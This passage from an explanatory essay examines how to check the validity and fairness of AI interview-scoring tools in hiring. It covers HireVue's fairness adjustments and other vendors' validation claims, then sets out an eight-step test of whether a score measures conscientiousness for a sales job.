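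They describe fairness in more detail. One table gives pass rates on the service orientation score for four ethnic groups, ranging from 47.2% to 52.2%, with two significance tests for each comparison. Another example shows how HireVue removed cues that revealed gender. Words about thinking contributed 0.19% of a model's performance but 7% of its gender difference, so HireVue deleted them. In another model, this kind of adjustment raised the ratio of women's to men's pass rates from .76 to .93, while agreement with evaluators fell only from .58 to .55. The adjustment is worthwhile if the deleted cues were irrelevant.

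HireVue's system was also supposed to withhold the score and send the interview to a person when the audio was poor, the answer was too short or the language was unexpected. This safeguard would have helped in the test with the German encyclopedia entry.

The paper reports correlations of .25 to .49 with outcomes for six employers, including .34 with truck or bus drivers' safety behaviour and .42 with technology sales. These are higher than the average of .24 in HireVue's 2024 study, but they come from custom models trained to predict each employer's outcome directly. Leutner and colleagues say that the agreement figures come from people left out of training, but they don't say this about the outcome figures.

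The paper reports no retest reliability, no correlations between scores for different competencies, and no evidence on whether applicants answer differently when they know that software will score them. HireVue's 2024 study later reported the correlations between competencies, which were high.

Other vendors' public claims are harder to evaluate. Talent Select AI scores personality, motivation and competencies from the words in interview transcripts, and its product director said in SHRM's *Employers Fear Using AI Candidate Assessments* that a validation study had included 66,000 participants. A sample that large would be enough to estimate a correlation to within about .01, but a buyer also needs to know which measures the company correlated.

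In *What is the EU AI Act?*, SHL promises to trace every score to a defined competency, check its validation data for bias, and monitor its models continuously. These are sensible commitments. Tracing a score to a definition is a necessary start because it shows what the vendor meant to measure, and the employer should then ask for the correlations.

Many employers don't ask for evidence of validity before using an AI hiring tool. According to the CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, organisations often lack the expertise to vet AI tools, and instead trust the vendor and copy what others are doing.

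### Testing one claim: "this score measures conscientiousness for a sales job"

An employer and vendor could test this claim in eight steps. The professional texts set no numerical limits, so the cutoffs suggested here are judgements. A company that uses the score only to decide whom to call first could reasonably relax some of these cutoffs.

Job analysis comes first because it is inexpensive. An analyst watches and interviews salespeople, lists their tasks, and identifies those that organised and persistent people do better. These probably include following up leads and keeping accurate records. If nobody can name such tasks, or they hardly affect results, the employer should stop and look for a measure of something that does, which may be persuasion.

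The next decision is which labels to use. Good labels would be conscientiousness ratings from several colleagues who have worked with each person for months. A language-model scorer doesn't need labels for training, but the later tests still need the same ratings as a standard. If two colleagues' ratings correlate at .30, the average of three has a reliability of .56, which is usable. If they correlate at only .10, the reliability is .25, and the project should stop until better ratings are available. It should also stop if the only labels are past hiring decisions or strangers' impressions of the same recordings.

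A test of reliability has the same people take two interviews a few weeks apart, with different questions. The typical error in one person's score, in standard deviations, is √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two interviews. At .65, the figure for Hickman and colleagues' conscientiousness models, the error is 0.59. Two applicants would then have to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations before the employer could be 95% confident the difference was real. It is reasonable to stop using the score to reject people if the retest correlation is below .70. Many human interviews would fail this test too, and employers should hold them to the same standard.

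The convergent and discriminant tests compare the score with colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness, their ratings of extraversion, and a separate measure of fluency. The score should clearly correlate more strongly with conscientiousness than with the other two. If the true correlations are .40 with conscientiousness and .25 with extraversion, and the two sets of ratings correlate .30 with each other, the researchers need about 420 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deployment should stop if the difference doesn't appear. A model like the one that correlated .54 with both rated conscientiousness and rated extraversion would fail this test.

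Edit tests are much cheaper and could run in parallel. The tester changes the background, the microphone or the wording of a few hundred answers and rescores them. Deployment should stop if an edit shifts scores by more than about 0.1 standard deviations on average, or if it moves noticeably more people across the cutoff than rescoring the unedited answers does. The tester should also make edits that ought to lower the score, such as changing "I checked the figures twice" to "I sent the figures without checking". If the score doesn't fall, the software isn't using the evidence in the answer. If the software gives a normal score to an answer in the wrong language, nobody should use it until the vendor has fixed that.

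The tests for measurement bias use the colleague ratings in place of the trait itself. The researchers fit

score = a + b × rating + c × group

and look at c. Unreliable ratings complicate this. Suppose two groups really differ by 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and the score measures the trait perfectly. If the ratings have a reliability of .60 within each group, c will still come out at 2 points, because the ratings only partly adjust for the real difference. The researchers should therefore correct for unreliability before they call the score biased. A gap that remains after the correction, and is large enough to change who passes, should stop deployment. So should a vendor's inability to show any results for second-language speakers or people with speech impairments, if such people will be applying. A selection-rate ratio above .80 is worth having for legal reasons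 but can't replace this test.

The local criterion study then compares scores with sales results. The correlation can be suspiciously high as well as too low. Leutner and colleagues cite research in which conscientiousness correlated .08 to .23 with supervisors' ratings of performance. Suppose the true figure for this sales job is .23 and the interview score correlates .50 with conscientiousness. If the score predicts sales only through conscientiousness, its correlation with sales should be about .12. An employer who finds .30 has a useful predictor, but most of its value probably comes from something other than conscientiousness.

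Detecting a correlation of .12 requires a sample of nearly 600 salespeople, so most employers would need pooled data or a study of a similar job. If a large enough study finds no relationship, the employer should stop using the score. If the relationship disappears among equally fluent people, the employer could still use the score to measure fluency, provided the job needs it, but should stop calling the score "conscientiousness".

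Finally, the vendor will change its model, so the employer should rescore its stored interviews before each switch. Even if the old and new scores correlate at .90, about three in ten of the people in the top 10% would drop out of it. If the correlation is lower, the employer should not accept the update until the vendor has repeated the reliability, discriminant, edit and bias tests on the new version. If the vendor can't say when its model changes, or won't keep the old version running until those tests are done, the employer can't carry out this step and shouldn't rely on the earlier results.
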